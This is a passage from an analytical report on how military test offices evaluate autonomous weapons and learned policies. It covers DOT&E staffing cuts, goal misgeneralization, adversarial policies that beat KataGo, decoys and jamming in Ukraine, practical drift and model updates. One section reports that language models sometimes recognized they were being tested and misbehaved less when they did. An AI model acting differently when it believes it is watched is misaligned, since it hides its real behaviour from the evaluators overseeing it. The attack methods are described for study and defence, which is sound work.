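Officials are fairly open about this limit. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, calls testing adequate if it represents the depth, breadth and complexity of the expected environment "to the greatest extent practicable". The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, checks whether weapons work when troops use them under realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) acknowledges that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not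 feasible".

### Exercises, alerts, inspections and war games

Forces test written procedures by having people carry them out. In a staff exercise, a headquarters responds to a script of messages and reports as it would in a war. An exercise can show that two instructions conflict, or that an approval takes an hour when the plan allows ten minutes. In an alert, crews load and move their aircraft or missiles, so commanders learn how long it takes and how much equipment is broken. Inspectors from outside the unit, who sometimes arrive without notice, check whether people know their procedures. War games add an opponent who makes decisions in response to the other side's moves.

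These methods produce very few trials. A headquarters that holds four large exercises a year without a serious failure has 12 clean trials after three years, by which time much of its staff has moved on. At 95 percent confidence, that record is consistent with a failure rate as high as 22 percent. Exercises are worthwhile because they expose particular faults, and participants can explain afterwards why they departed from the written procedure. Interpretability researchers have to work hard to get a comparable explanation from a neural network.

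Exercises are weakest at showing how people will behave when they are afraid. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner during a gunfight with Iranian boats, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system recorded the airliner climbing, but sailors in the combat center reported that it was descending toward them. The Navy's investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what the sailors perceived. An exercise can add noise, lost sleep and time pressure, but participants know that nobody is going to die.

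People also prepare specifically to pass tests. In 2014 the Air Force suspended dozens of nuclear missile launch officers in Montana over cheating on their monthly proficiency exams. A commander who looked only at the unit's scores would have learned little about how well its officers knew their procedures.

Organizers can spoil a war game by protecting the plan it is meant to test. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception, and his first missile salvo sank 16 simulated American ships. The controllers put the ships back in the game and later restricted what he could do. The reset was fair because other events needed a fleet, but the rest of the game tested the American plan against an opponent who could no longer use his best ideas. In 1961, General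 Power had the game material on the nuclear plan destroyed, which left even less to learn from.

### Simulation, ranges and adversarial trials

A simulator can run a learned policy through 600,000 engagements overnight, but the rule of three then bounds the failure rate only inside the simulator. Suppose a battery never fails in a million simulated engagements, but 2 percent of real engagements involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a transponder that responds intermittently. The battery could fail in all of those, so its real failure rate could be 2 percent. More simulated trials would not reduce this figure. Testers have to compare the simulator's predictions with real events, which costs money. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one master plan because the programs lacked the resources to check their simulations properly.

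Trials on a test range use real aircraft, weather and sensors, so they can reveal what a simulator lacks. But they are slow, and safety rules keep testers from creating some of the most dangerous situations. DOT&E lists other common gaps, including arctic and tropical conditions and networks that testers are not allowed to attack. The range may also offer too little variety. A drone that learns or practices on the same few wrecked tanks in the same stretch of desert may be responding partly to the desert. Testers often combine methods in live, virtual and constructive testing, where real vehicles, people in simulators and computer-generated forces take part in one event.

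The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains how to test AI-enabled weapons under operational conditions. Its most useful requirement is that testers hold an independent set of cases that shares nothing with the training data, includes out-of-distribution examples, and stays hidden from the developers. Otherwise, developers can fix each failure and rerun the same cases until the system passes, which proves little because they have fitted it to the test.

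The manual also mentions three techniques that make better use of limited trials:

- In differential testing, testers give two systems the same inputs and look for disagreements. This would have exposed the difference between the two patrol-boat policies.
- In combinatorial testing, testers make sure that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. With ten conditions that each have three settings, there are 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen trials cover every pair.
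- In fuzz testing, testers feed in random or malformed data to see what breaks.

In adversarial trials, a team tries to make the system fail by using decoys, jamming or altered images. These trials are good at finding faults, but the team picks its cases for their difficulty, so the rule of three doesn't apply. A clean result shows only that this team found no faults in the time it had. Even with all these methods, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It adds that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the weapon's user to its designers, developers and testers.

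### Systems that recognize a test

A routine can pass a test because it behaves differently during tests. Engineers have deliberately hand-coded software to do this. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced their pollution only during them. Regulators exposed the deception in 2015. Investigators can find such a rule in the code because a programmer wrote it there.

Language models can learn to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it. In 2025 and 2026, evaluators at AI companies and government institutes reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and that some misbehaved less when they did. This matters for a staff that uses a language model to summarize intelligence or run a group of software agents. It matters much less for a missile's recognition network, which has no comparable notion of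 a test, although it can respond to features that only a test range has.

Realistic tests reduce the problem, but it is hard to know how realistic they need to be. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 safety benchmarks and found that the realism of the test environment systematically affected how safe the agents appeared. They also ran 12 models through four of the benchmarks. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is natural, since the four benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk. Still, if a program office relies on a single published score, that score may reflect the choice of test more than the safety of the model.

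One remedy is to connect the model to the real flow of reports and log its recommendations without letting anyone act on them. The model then has few clues that it is being tested, much like a unit inspected without notice. But a test run in peacetime uses peacetime reports, so it may reveal little about how the model would respond in a crisis. A model may also mistake a real crisis for an invented scenario, because most of the crises in its training and testing were invented. Testers have hardly begun to examine this danger.

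### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after rifles jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress, so the services that want a weapon do not make the final judgment on whether it works. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and any functions the law did not require. He estimated this would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

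The office's authorized civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its staffing table adds up to 45 posts by January 2026, a partial recovery, though it accounts for only 89 of the original 126. Weapon programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, which the office attributes to a review that merged some entries and removed others. Remaining officers told GAO that they had more programs to cover, some in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

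The office's output has not yet obviously declined. DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations in fiscal year 2025, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, similar to the results of the previous nine years. But the fiscal year ended in September 2025, four months after the order, so officers had probably planned much of that testing before the cuts. In ten of its 28 evaluation reports, the office lacked enough data to judge fully whether the weapon was effective, suitable or survivable.

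Testing of autonomous weapons has two further gaps. As issued in December 2024, the Department of Defense manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, though the department promises to cover them when test methods mature. The manual therefore excludes agents like the one that flew the X-62A in mock dogfights, and any language model on a commander's staff. Many new systems may also avoid DOT&E oversight. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track purchasing route called the middle tier.

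Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By the end of July, the office had removed its public annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). An analyst who wants to know how a weapon performed may now need a saved copy or help from a congressional office.

Congress has considered stricter standards. According to Arms Control Today, a draft defense bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would write test criteria for autonomous weapons into law and have DOT&E check that the weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries", though the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Senator Schiff's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), proposes design and safety requirements. Neither bill was law by mid-September, when the two chambers were about to negotiate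 a final defense bill, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group.

The Senate committee's bill would also give a new drone command "some test and evaluation authorities", a committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026). A command that exists to get drones to the front quickly would then test some of them itself, which is the conflict of interest Congress tried to remove in 1983.

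## What routines do when an adversary acts in a new way

Even a well-funded and independent test office can only test situations that someone has thought of, and an enemy has good reason to look for others. A clever enemy can defeat both written orders and trained networks. But a crew following a bad order often realizes that something is wrong, while a trained network usually carries on and may output a confidence score near 100 percent.

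### Confidence outside the training range

Training never measures what a policy does outside the examples or simulated situations engineers supply. Engineers use "distribution shift" to mean any difference between the situations in training and those in use, whether it comes from a new season, a new theater or an enemy's trick. An ordinary policy does not check whether an input is familiar, so it produces an answer either way.

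The two patrol-boat devices show why that answer can look so certain. Many recognizers convert their score into a confidence with this formula:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of zero means 50 percent confidence that a warning is needed, and higher scores approach 100 percent. The device with weights 3 and −2 gave the ordinary speedboat a score of 2, or 88 percent confidence. It gave the fast boat from its training a 7, or 99.9 percent, and the airliner a 15, or 99.99997 percent. The device with the other weights gave the airliner −90, so it would be even more confident that no warning was needed. Both devices are most confident about the airliner, the one object unlike anything in their training.

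This happens because the score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "warn" and "stay silent", not on how close it lies to the training examples. Networks built from ReLUs, like the ACAS Xu prototypes, tend to behave the same way. Far from their training data, their output becomes a weighted sum of the inputs, which usually keeps growing as the input moves farther from that data. A recognizer that has to divide 100 percent among "tank", "truck" and "empty field" will do so even when its camera shows a combine harvester.

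Accidents expose a policy's weak spots only occasionally, but an opponent can search for them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that a fixed policy makes this search simpler. Because the policy does not adapt, the attacker can treat it as part of an environment with fixed rules and train against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Engineers freeze a policy's weights so that the military deploys exactly what the testers approved, but this also means that an enemy who obtains a copy can practice against a policy that will not change.

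An adversary's new behavior can cause several kinds of failure that need different fixes. A learned policy may misinterpret its sensor data. It may interpret the situation well enough but skillfully pursue a goal its owners never intended. Or an opponent may cause it to blunder by acting in ways no ordinary opponent would.

### Misreading in the field

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a DARPA test of a robot that was supposed to detect people. Engineers spent six days improving the detector while Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one came disguised as a fir tree. The detector missed all eight. A human sentry would have noticed the box, though one anecdote about an early detector is weak evidence about today's detectors.

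Both armies in Ukraine now constantly use this kind of deception. The evidence is patchy, because each side has reasons to exaggerate and outsiders seldom learn which part of a weapon failed. Russian crews began laying car tires on the wings of parked bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained in 2024 that the tires made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognize an aircraft. When Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, they hit bombers with tires on their wings. People steered those drones by video for most of the flight, so the attack suggests that tires don't fool a person but doesn't settle whether they fool a computer-vision model.

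Decoys fool people as well. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, after Russian drone crews reported the copies as real.

Jamming defeats coded routines too. The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by satellite signals and has no learned parts. The researcher Daniel Patt told Congress in 2024 that the shell's success rate in Ukraine had fallen from 70 percent to 6 percent within six weeks as Russian forces adapted their jamming. Jamming also cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, which is a major reason both armies have added learned guidance for the last few hundred meters. Once the link is cut, the network can keep tracking the target, but nobody can correct it if it switches from a tank to the burnt-out wreck beside it.

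### Pursuing the wrong goal skillfully

A policy can fail even when its sensors work and no adversary is disguised. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies well. They had learned to run right, which in training had earned the same reward as seeking the coin.

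The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which they define as a policy earning little reward in a new environment but still acting in a goal-directed way. To check for goal-directed behavior, a researcher calculates whether the observed path is more probable for a range of goal-seeking agents than for a range of arbitrary policies.

A failure caused by incompetence is usually easy to recognize, as when a drone flies into a hill. A drone that flawlessly escorts the wrong truck appears to be working until someone attacks the truck it was supposed to protect.

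The other experiments produced the same pattern with different cues. A simulated mouse that had always found its cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going there after the cheese moved. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. In another maze, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys, and keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

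When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. Both remedies require someone to guess which feature to vary. The coin's position is an obvious candidate in CoinRun, but a simulated battle has hundreds of candidates, such as the time of day or the direction from which the enemy usually comes.

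*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to reduce the guessing. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets in a situation and the most it could have gotten there. Suppose one training level in 1,000 has its coin in an unusual place, and a policy that runs past the coin loses the full reward of 10 points. Averaged over all levels, the mistake lowers the score by only 0.01 points, so ordinary training may never correct it. A procedure that tries to minimize the largest regret keeps returning to that level, where the regret is 10 points, until the policy improves. In small grid worlds, such procedures resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary randomized training, though they did not always reach the ideal policy. They can't help if the simulator is unable to generate the situation that matters.

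Behavior outside training seems to have some order. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 small agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in sequence. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, including shapes and a color that no agent had pursued in training. In the main group of 108 agents, a simple ranking of the objects correctly predicted, for about 90 percent of pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than color, and a goal from the first stage of training still influenced agents after a second stage had replaced it.

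Brown and Young also built a model with 57 adjustable numbers that predicted these preferences from the training history alone. They fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, but it also predicted the choices of agents with two. The work used toy mazes and a single kind of network, and nobody has shown that the method works on a weapon. Still, a buyer who wants to predict what a learned policy will do should ask the supplier for the policy's whole training history, including earlier tasks that seem irrelevant.

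### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained for at least 680 million time steps against old versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The normal blocker stopped the runner 47 percent of the time. The team trained a new blocker for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for the result of each game. This blocker won 86 percent of games. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

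To find out whether the blocker's posture caused the falls, the team replaced the runner's information about the blocker with a typical starting position, so the runner could no longer see the blocker's movements. The runner then beat the strange blocker in 99 percent of games, but the normal blocker stopped it in 78 percent, up from 47 percent. Seeing the opponent helped the runner in ordinary play but also let the attacker manipulate it.

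Unusual behavior alone rarely beat the policies. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games against the runner and in simulated sumo, although they won 30 to 50 percent in a penalty shootout. A policy can therefore cope well with odd behavior that isn't aimed at it and still lose to an opponent trained to beat it. The attack also worked much less well on four-legged robots than on humanoid ones, whose opponents have more joints to put in misleading positions.

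Retraining the runner against the strange blocker cut that blocker's success to about 10 percent. A runner retrained only against the strange blocker could no longer play well against the normal one. A runner retrained against both lost to the normal blocker 57 percent of the time, up from 48 percent in the same test before retraining. When the team trained new blockers against the retrained runners, the new blockers won at least as often as the original strange blocker had. They won by physically tripping the runner, so retraining had probably removed the confusion but left a cruder weakness. Training one adversarial blocker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

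### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Those robots were clumsy, so a stronger policy might resist better. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it can also search ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

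Their first attacker was trained with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team then added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

The team repeated the attack on the protected program, this time using about 14 percent of KataGo's training computation, and the new attacker found a better trick. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. Although human amateurs beat this attacker, it won 95.7 percent of games against the protected program at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human player. It also won 72 percent of 50 games against the unprotected program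 at ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

KataGo's estimates gave no useful warning that it was losing. For most of a losing game, it typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent, and that estimate often dropped sharply only one move before KataGo lost its ring of stones.

The attacker could query KataGo's network as often as it liked, which an enemy normally cannot do with a fielded weapon. Against two other Go programs, which it had not practiced on, the attacker won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of games. But a Go expert on the team learned the attacker's method from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. An enemy with a captured weapon, or with many recorded engagements, might learn in a similar way.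 Heavy use by friendly forces would not necessarily reveal such a weakness first. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and apparently none had exploited its weakness.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table also includes the ban on early passing.

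| Defense | Result against the known attack | Result against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Coded ban on early passing | Won all 1,000 games | Ring attack won 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Training on positions from the ring attack | Never lost to the original attacker | New ring attack won 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | Soon won over 95% against each round's attacker | New ring attack won 81% at 512 visits, using under 5% of the defender's computation |
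| Different network design (a vision transformer) | Still vulnerable to the ring attack | Variants of the ring attack also won |

In the first three cases, the defense worked against the attack its designers knew about. Wang and colleagues also found that after the developer retrained KataGo, an attacker needed more computation for each gain in its win rate, and they thought much more retraining might make KataGo impractical to exploit. But a person can learn in a minute to protect a ring of stones, while nobody has a way to give KataGo that instruction. It needs thousands of examples, and even then it seems to learn particular rings instead of the general idea.

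### Whether larger and newer systems resist better

The vision transformer in the Go tests had a more modern design than KataGo, and the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman. It still lost, which suggests that the weakness came from self-play training and not from KataGo's older design.

Making the models larger doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests language-model agents that use software tools, comparing versions of the same model that range from 8 billion to 32 billion weights. The larger versions did better under normal conditions. The test then changed one part of the task at a time: what the agent observed, the actions it could take, its reward, or the way the environment responded. Changes to observations reduced performance only slightly at any size. When the reward or the environment's responses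 changed, the larger models mostly lost as much performance as the smaller ones, and sometimes more. In the one family where the largest model lost least, it still lost 40 percent after changes to the reward and 22 percent after changes to the responses.

These models are small compared with the best current ones, so the result does not show how a frontier model would do. Large models can behave unexpectedly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that some escalated suddenly when playing governments in simulated crises. A supplier who argues that the next version will cope with surprises because it is bigger should have to show this with tests under changed conditions, since better average scores don't establish it.

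### When an enemy learns a written routine

People who follow orders can become just as exploitable. On March 27, 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a Serbian battery used a type of missile from the early 1960s to shoot down an American F-117, a stealth aircraft that is hard for most radars to detect. American planners had sent F-117s along much the same routes on successive nights, and observers near the aircraft's base in Italy reported takeoffs. The battery's commander, Zoltán Dani, therefore knew roughly when and where to look, and could limit his targeting radar to bursts of a few seconds, too short for NATO aircraft to attack it.

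Accounts differ on how much other factors contributed to the shootdown, including Dani's old long-wavelength radar and the absence of American jamming aircraft that night. Of all these factors, planners could still change the routes most easily. No other F-117 went down during the campaign, although Serbian fire may have damaged one.

The Air Force had made this mistake on a larger scale in December 1972. Planners at Strategic Air Command in Omaha, where the SIOP staff also worked, sent B-52 bombers over Hanoi in long columns that followed the same track and made the same turn after bombing. They lost three aircraft on the first night and none on the second, so they kept the plan. On the third night, North Vietnamese missile crews shot down six of 99 bombers. The planners had taken one night without losses as evidence that the routine was safe, while the defenders were still learning it.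 The planners then changed the tactics, and on December 26 the bombers came in from several directions within about 15 minutes, with two of 120 lost.

A frozen machine policy repeats itself more exactly than a bomber column. Crews get bored, improvise and make mistakes, so an enemy has more trouble recognizing their pattern.

### How each failure shows itself and how fast owners can repair it

The failures differ in how soon an owner is likely to notice them, and in what a quick repair leaves undone.

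| Failure | What the owner is likely to see | Quick repair | What may remain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy misreads its input | Attacks on decoys, or real targets ignored, with high confidence scores | Add new images and retrain | The enemy changes the disguise |
| Learned policy pursues the wrong goal | Smooth behavior that looks like success | Vary the misleading feature in training | Other misleading features that nobody has guessed |
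| Opponent steers a learned policy | Sudden defeats by a weak-looking opponent | Retrain against that opponent, or add an outer limit | A new attack, and sometimes worse play against normal opponents |
| Enemy learns a written routine | Losses at the same place or time | Issue a new order | The new order can become a pattern too |

A new order can take effect the same night, and crews can apply its purpose to cases it doesn't mention. But sometimes no one issues the order, as when the SIOP's damage calculations went uncorrected. Retraining a recognizer may take only hours once engineers have the right images, but someone has to recover those images from the front, and testers should then check that the retrained model still recognizes what it did before. An outer limit on the policy's actions is quicker to write and test. It suits tricks that an engineer can describe exactly, such as getting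 a Go program to pass too early, but is little use against a tank under a new kind of netting.

A Go match in July 2026 shows, on a small scale, how differently people and frozen policies adapt. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start. 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, then won the next two. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin changed plans for the second game, choosing a long standard opening that used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He apparently won by sound conventional play rather than the ring trick, and he had the head start and far more thinking time. KataGo presumably played with the same weights throughout, so it had no comparable way to learn between games.

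### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing over control

A person may handle surprises better than a machine, so one safeguard is to have the machine detect unfamiliar situations and alert someone. The simplest detector is a confidence threshold, which lets the system act alone only when its confidence is high enough. This catches borderline cases, but it would have missed the airliner and the ring of stones, because the system's confidence would have been above the threshold in both cases.

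Engineers can instead check whether an input resembles the training data. When a few numbers describe the situation, a range check works well. For the patrol-boat device, a coded rule that refers anything faster than 60 knots to the crew would have caught the airliner. For camera images, engineers can record the values inside the network during normal operation and raise an alarm when new values look improbable. Gleave and colleagues tried the analysis behind such an alarm on their simulated robots, and the strange opponents produced the least probable internal values. But in the humanoid sumo game, ordinary opponents that the robot had not met before looked as improbable as ones moving at random, so an alarm built this way would have gone off for every new but harmless opponent.

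Another approach is to train several policies separately and call a person when they disagree, as the two patrol-boat devices do about the airliner. This works less well when the policies share a weakness. The ring attack beat programs from several developers, so a group of those programs might have agreed on the same mistake.

An agent can also learn when to ask for help. Trinh and Nguyen (2024) tested this on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Asking a supervisor consistently improved the results, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made a mistake. This was probably because the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. The agent had never needed the coin to earn its reward, so a misplaced coin did not make it uncertain.

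Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs can raise mostly false alarms when such inputs are rare. Suppose one recognizes 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of familiar ones. If 10 of 10,000 tracks in peacetime are unfamiliar, it will raise about 9.5 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so only about one alarm in 54 is real. Operators soon stop taking such alarms seriously. In a crisis, a larger share of the alarms is correct, but they come too often. If half of 1,000 tracks in an hour are unfamiliar, the same detector will alert an operator about 500 times, or once every seven seconds.

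The person who takes over also needs time to understand the situation, and the crew of the invented air-base battery had only 80 seconds. A jammed drone may be unable to reach an operator at all, because the force gave it learned guidance for the times when the link is down. Its designers have to choose in advance whether it continues or breaks off, and the enemy can find out which. An enemy who understands the handover can also trigger it by sending enough strange but harmless objects to occupy every operator before the real attack arrives.

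## Tracking changes: revised orders, lapsed practice and model updates

Every repair to a routine, whether a new bomber route or a retrained recognizer, makes some earlier evidence about it out of date. An examiner who read last year's order or tested last year's weights has to find out what has changed and how much of that work still applies. This is usually easy for a written order, as long as people still follow it. With a learned policy, the examiner can easily tell that something changed but will have trouble describing what.

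### How a written order changes

A staff drafts a new order and circulates it for comment, an authorized official signs it, and it takes effect on a stated date. Headquarters then distributes it, and units train on it. A signed order has no effect on a crew that has not received it, so an examiner should ask for the training records as well as the signature page.

Changes to a written directive can be easy to trace, as with Directive 3000.09. The first page of the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), gives its effective date, the deputy secretary who approved it, and the 2012 directive it cancels. That earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), was amended once, in 2017, and according to its text the changes only updated organizational titles and references. Anyone can check whether a copy is current in *DoW Issuances*,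 a public list from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) that gives the date of each directive and of its latest change.

Readers can also compare two versions of a written policy side by side, so people who disagree about the policy can still agree on how much it has changed. Paul Scharre compared the old and new directives passage by passage for the think tank CNAS (2023). The old directive covered "manned and unmanned platforms", for instance, and the new one refers to platforms that people operate remotely or from on board, which Scharre called a slight change. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, also concluded that the new version did not radically change the old one.

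The 2012 version called for regression tests after a software change, to check that everything that worked before still worked. In a small revision, the 2023 version drops the term and calls for testing by the "best-available DoD means and methods", which leaves the choice of test more open.

Orders can still cause confusion when they change quickly. In November 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance he had only recently announced (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A unit that had already filed the first copy would have to find out about the second.

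### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

Comparing versions of a text does not show changes in practice that people made without revising the text. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect the Kurds there. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling this no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. All 26 people on board died, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation. An AWACS radar aircraft was controlling both flights.

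Written procedures should have kept the two flights apart, but practice had departed from them in several ways. The airspace order required fighters to sweep the zone each day before any other aircraft entered, but Army helicopters regularly went in first. Aircraft entering the zone had to change their radio frequency and identification code, but the helicopter crews kept using the ones meant for outside it, and the AWACS controllers had grown used to this. The daily flight schedule gave no details of the helicopter flight, so the AWACS controller did not tell the F-15 pilots about it, according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*.

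The lead F-15 pilot queried the helicopters electronically. One type of query brought no reply, and another brought only a momentary one. The pilots flew past to identify the helicopters by sight, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Mi-24s, and fired.

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, attributed the accident in his book *Friendly Fire* to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write rules for the worst case, when every unit depends closely on the others. On most days the units hardly affect one another, so the full rules look like wasted effort, and each unit keeps only the parts that help with its own work. This can go on for years without harm. When the units depend on each other again, each assumes that the others are following the written rules. The F-15 pilots expected no friendly aircraft ahead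 of them because there would have been none if everyone had followed the airspace order.

Drift explains only part of the shootdown. The pilots also misidentified two helicopters that they had gone to look at, and a better look would have saved 26 lives regardless of the procedures. Snook reconstructed events afterwards, and many units must have drifted in similar ways without hurting anyone. Some drift is an improvement, because crews learn things that the people who wrote the procedure did not know. But an examiner who had read only the airspace order would have wrongly predicted where the helicopters would be, when they would arrive and how they would identify themselves.

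Inspectors may miss drift because crews tend to return to the written procedure when watched. Routine records are more revealing. An AWACS records the signals it receives, so someone who compared a week of identification codes with the airspace order could have found the mismatch before the accident. An examiner can also ask the newest member of a crew what the others taught them to skip.

Drift can also change what a weapon does even when its software stays the same. Tan gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by Anduril that can find and attack targets by itself. Its operators reportedly make the final decision on each attack, partly because standard procedure requires it. If busy operators got into the habit of approving every target the drone proposed, it would in practice be choosing its own targets, with no change to its manual or code.

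### How retraining changes unrelated behavior

Engineers who edit a hand-coded rule can usually keep the change local. Suppose attackers start drifting slowly toward ships in boats full of explosives, and the officers who own the patrol-boat device want it to warn a craft moving at 5 knots one kilometer away. An engineer can add a line to the hand-coded version that warns any craft closer than 1.2 kilometers, without changing how the device responds to craft farther away.

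The learned device with weights 3 and −2 gives the drifting boat a score of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and issues no warning. The training procedure adds the boat's speed and distance, 0.5 and 1, to the weights, which become 3.5 and −1. The boat now scores 1.75 − 1 = 0.75 and gets a warning. The device still classifies both original training examples correctly, with scores of 9.5 and −0.5. But it used to warn a 20-knot craft only within three kilometers, and it now does so out to seven. The officers asked for a change in how the device treats slow boats nearby, and the update also changed how it treats faster boats farther away. A check against every example in the training data would find no error.

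An update can also improve the average and make some cases worse. Here are invented results for two versions of a drone's recognizer, tested on the same 1,000 images:

| Images | Number | Old version right | Newly right | Newly wrong | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks in the open | 600 | 540 | 50 | 2 | 588 |
| Tanks under netting | 300 | 210 | 55 | 10 | 255 |
| Tractors | 100 | 98 | 1 | 29 | 70 |
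| Total | 1,000 | 848 | 106 | 41 | 913 |

Accuracy rises from 84.8 to 91.3 percent, and a supplier could truthfully advertise the new version as better at finding tanks. But the new version also mistakes 30 tractors in 100 for armored vehicles, up from 2. Of its 87 errors, 41 are regressions, meaning cases that the old version got right. Nearly half its errors are therefore on images where a crew had learned to trust the system.

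In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that replacing a system with a more accurate one could make a person and the system perform worse together, because the person had learned when to overrule the old version. They proposed a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, the score is 807 out of 848, or 95.2 percent, but this overall figure hides the worse result for tractors. Bansal and colleagues also showed that engineers can penalize regressions during training, usually with some loss of average accuracy.

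A program office can therefore ask a supplier for results by category and limit regressions in the categories where an error would kill the wrong people. With differential testing, testers would run both versions on recorded inputs and study only the images on which the outputs differ, about 147 here instead of 1,000. The comparison doesn't cover kinds of input missing from the recordings.

### Updates to language models

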